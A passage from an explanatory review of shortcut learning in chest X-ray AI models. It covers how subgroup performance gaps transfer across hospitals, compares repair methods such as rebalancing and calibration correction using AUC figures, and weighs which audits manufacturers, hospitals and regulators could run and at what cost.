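The team then ran the models on five outside collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but models with small gaps in Boston did not as reliably have small gaps elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest ones elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related.

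Choosing the models that encoded the least about age, sex or race gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Yang's team found that, among models trained on the same data, stronger encoding usually came with larger gaps. This is consistent with the findings of Brown and colleagues, who compared models trained on different data and found that equal encoding could come with very different gaps. Encoding can therefore help a developer choose between versions of a model, but it cannot show that any one of them uses a shortcut.

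Later studies report larger improvements, but mostly without testing at new hospitals. Boland and colleagues first train a "teacher" model on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut. A second model then learns from the full, biased dataset, guided by the teacher's predictions at several stages of the network. Developers only have to check the small set for the shortcut, which saves a lot of labelling. Boland and colleagues report that in many cases the second model did about as well as one trained on unbiased data, including on images from outside the training distribution.

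Müller and Berens compared disentanglement methods, which split a network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the confounder. The table gives the AUC on the inverted test sets. Rebalancing means showing the model the rare combinations more often during training.

| Method | Effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
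| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both together | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing, the simplest method, produced nearly all of the improvement for effusion. Adding disentanglement improved results noticeably only for drusen, where the confounder was artificial. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the benchmark does not show whether the repairs would work on images from another hospital.

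Kina and Petersen treat the shortcut as a problem of calibration, meaning how well a model's scores match the actual chance of disease. In their training data, about 75% of patients with a drain had a pneumothorax and about 25% of those without a drain did. A model trained on such data learns a different starting assumption for each group. Their correction converts a score *r* from the group's own rate of disease, π, to a common rate, π*:

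corrected score = (π*/π)*r* / [(π*/π)*r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − *r*)]

If the common rate is 50%, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25 for a patient with a drain and 0.75 for a patient without one. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted the correction for each group to a separate set of images.

The correction raised the standard network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on the difficult images but lowered it from 0.995 to about 0.73 on the easy ones, where drain and disease were both present or both absent. That drop overstates the loss, since the drain had inflated the 0.995. With MedSigLIP, a foundation model, the correction raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.87 on the difficult images and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 on the easy ones. The correction seems to have gone too far, because the model then did better on the difficult images than on the easy ones.

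The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A second model could detect drains, but each of its mistakes would shift a score in the wrong direction. The drain detector that Kina and Petersen used for labelling had an AUC of only 0.84, on a test of 60 images. They repeated the experiment on a second collection of X-rays but trained new models for it, so they did not test whether a correction made at one hospital works at another.

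The gain that Zhao and colleagues reported at outside hospitals is still the best sign that a fix for the drain shortcut can carry over, though other changes to the training may account for part of that gain.

### Who could run each test, and at what cost

| Test | Who could run it | Cases and labels | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic audit | Manufacturer or hospital | A few hundred diagnosed cases, subgroup labels and an expert to review errors | Unrecorded features, and shortcuts that give correct answers |
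| Balanced or inverted test set | Manufacturer or hospital | A label for the suspected feature and enough of the rare combinations | Features nobody suspects |
| Shortcut testing | Manufacturer | A label for the attribute on the training and test images, and about 125 training runs | Attributes nobody names |
| Pixel shuffling | Manufacturer | No new cases or labels, and one extra training run | Small objects, and shortcuts that work everywhere |

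The main work in a balanced test is finding the rare patients. Suppose a fifth of pneumothoraces have no drain. About 35 patients with a drain and 35 without are usually enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 70%, so someone would have to check about 175 pneumothorax images to find 35 without a drain. A more precise measurement, with the 139 patients per group that Walston and colleagues calculated, would require about 700 pneumothorax images. If 5% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding that many would require an archive of about 14,000 X-rays.

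A manufacturer can afford this testing more easily than a hospital and can combine data from several sites. Only the manufacturer can retrain the model. Software such as *SHORTKIT-ML*, which combines several ways of searching for shortcuts in a network's internal representations, is also useful only to someone with access to those representations.

The FDA could ask a manufacturer for any of these tests during review. Pixel shuffling would take the least effort, and a high AUC on shuffled images would give a reviewer good reason to ask where the sick and healthy patients came from. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators have already agreed on a guiding principle that developers should keep training and test data separate and consider differences between sites. Their method would measure the effect of those differences.

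A hospital can run an audit or a balanced test on its own archive if the manufacturer lets it try the software first. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers offer this access through a web portal or similar connection, which they argue provides most of the benefit of access to the model itself. If the hospital finds a problem, it can have staff check the results more closely, restrict the software to patients for whom it works, or stop using it.
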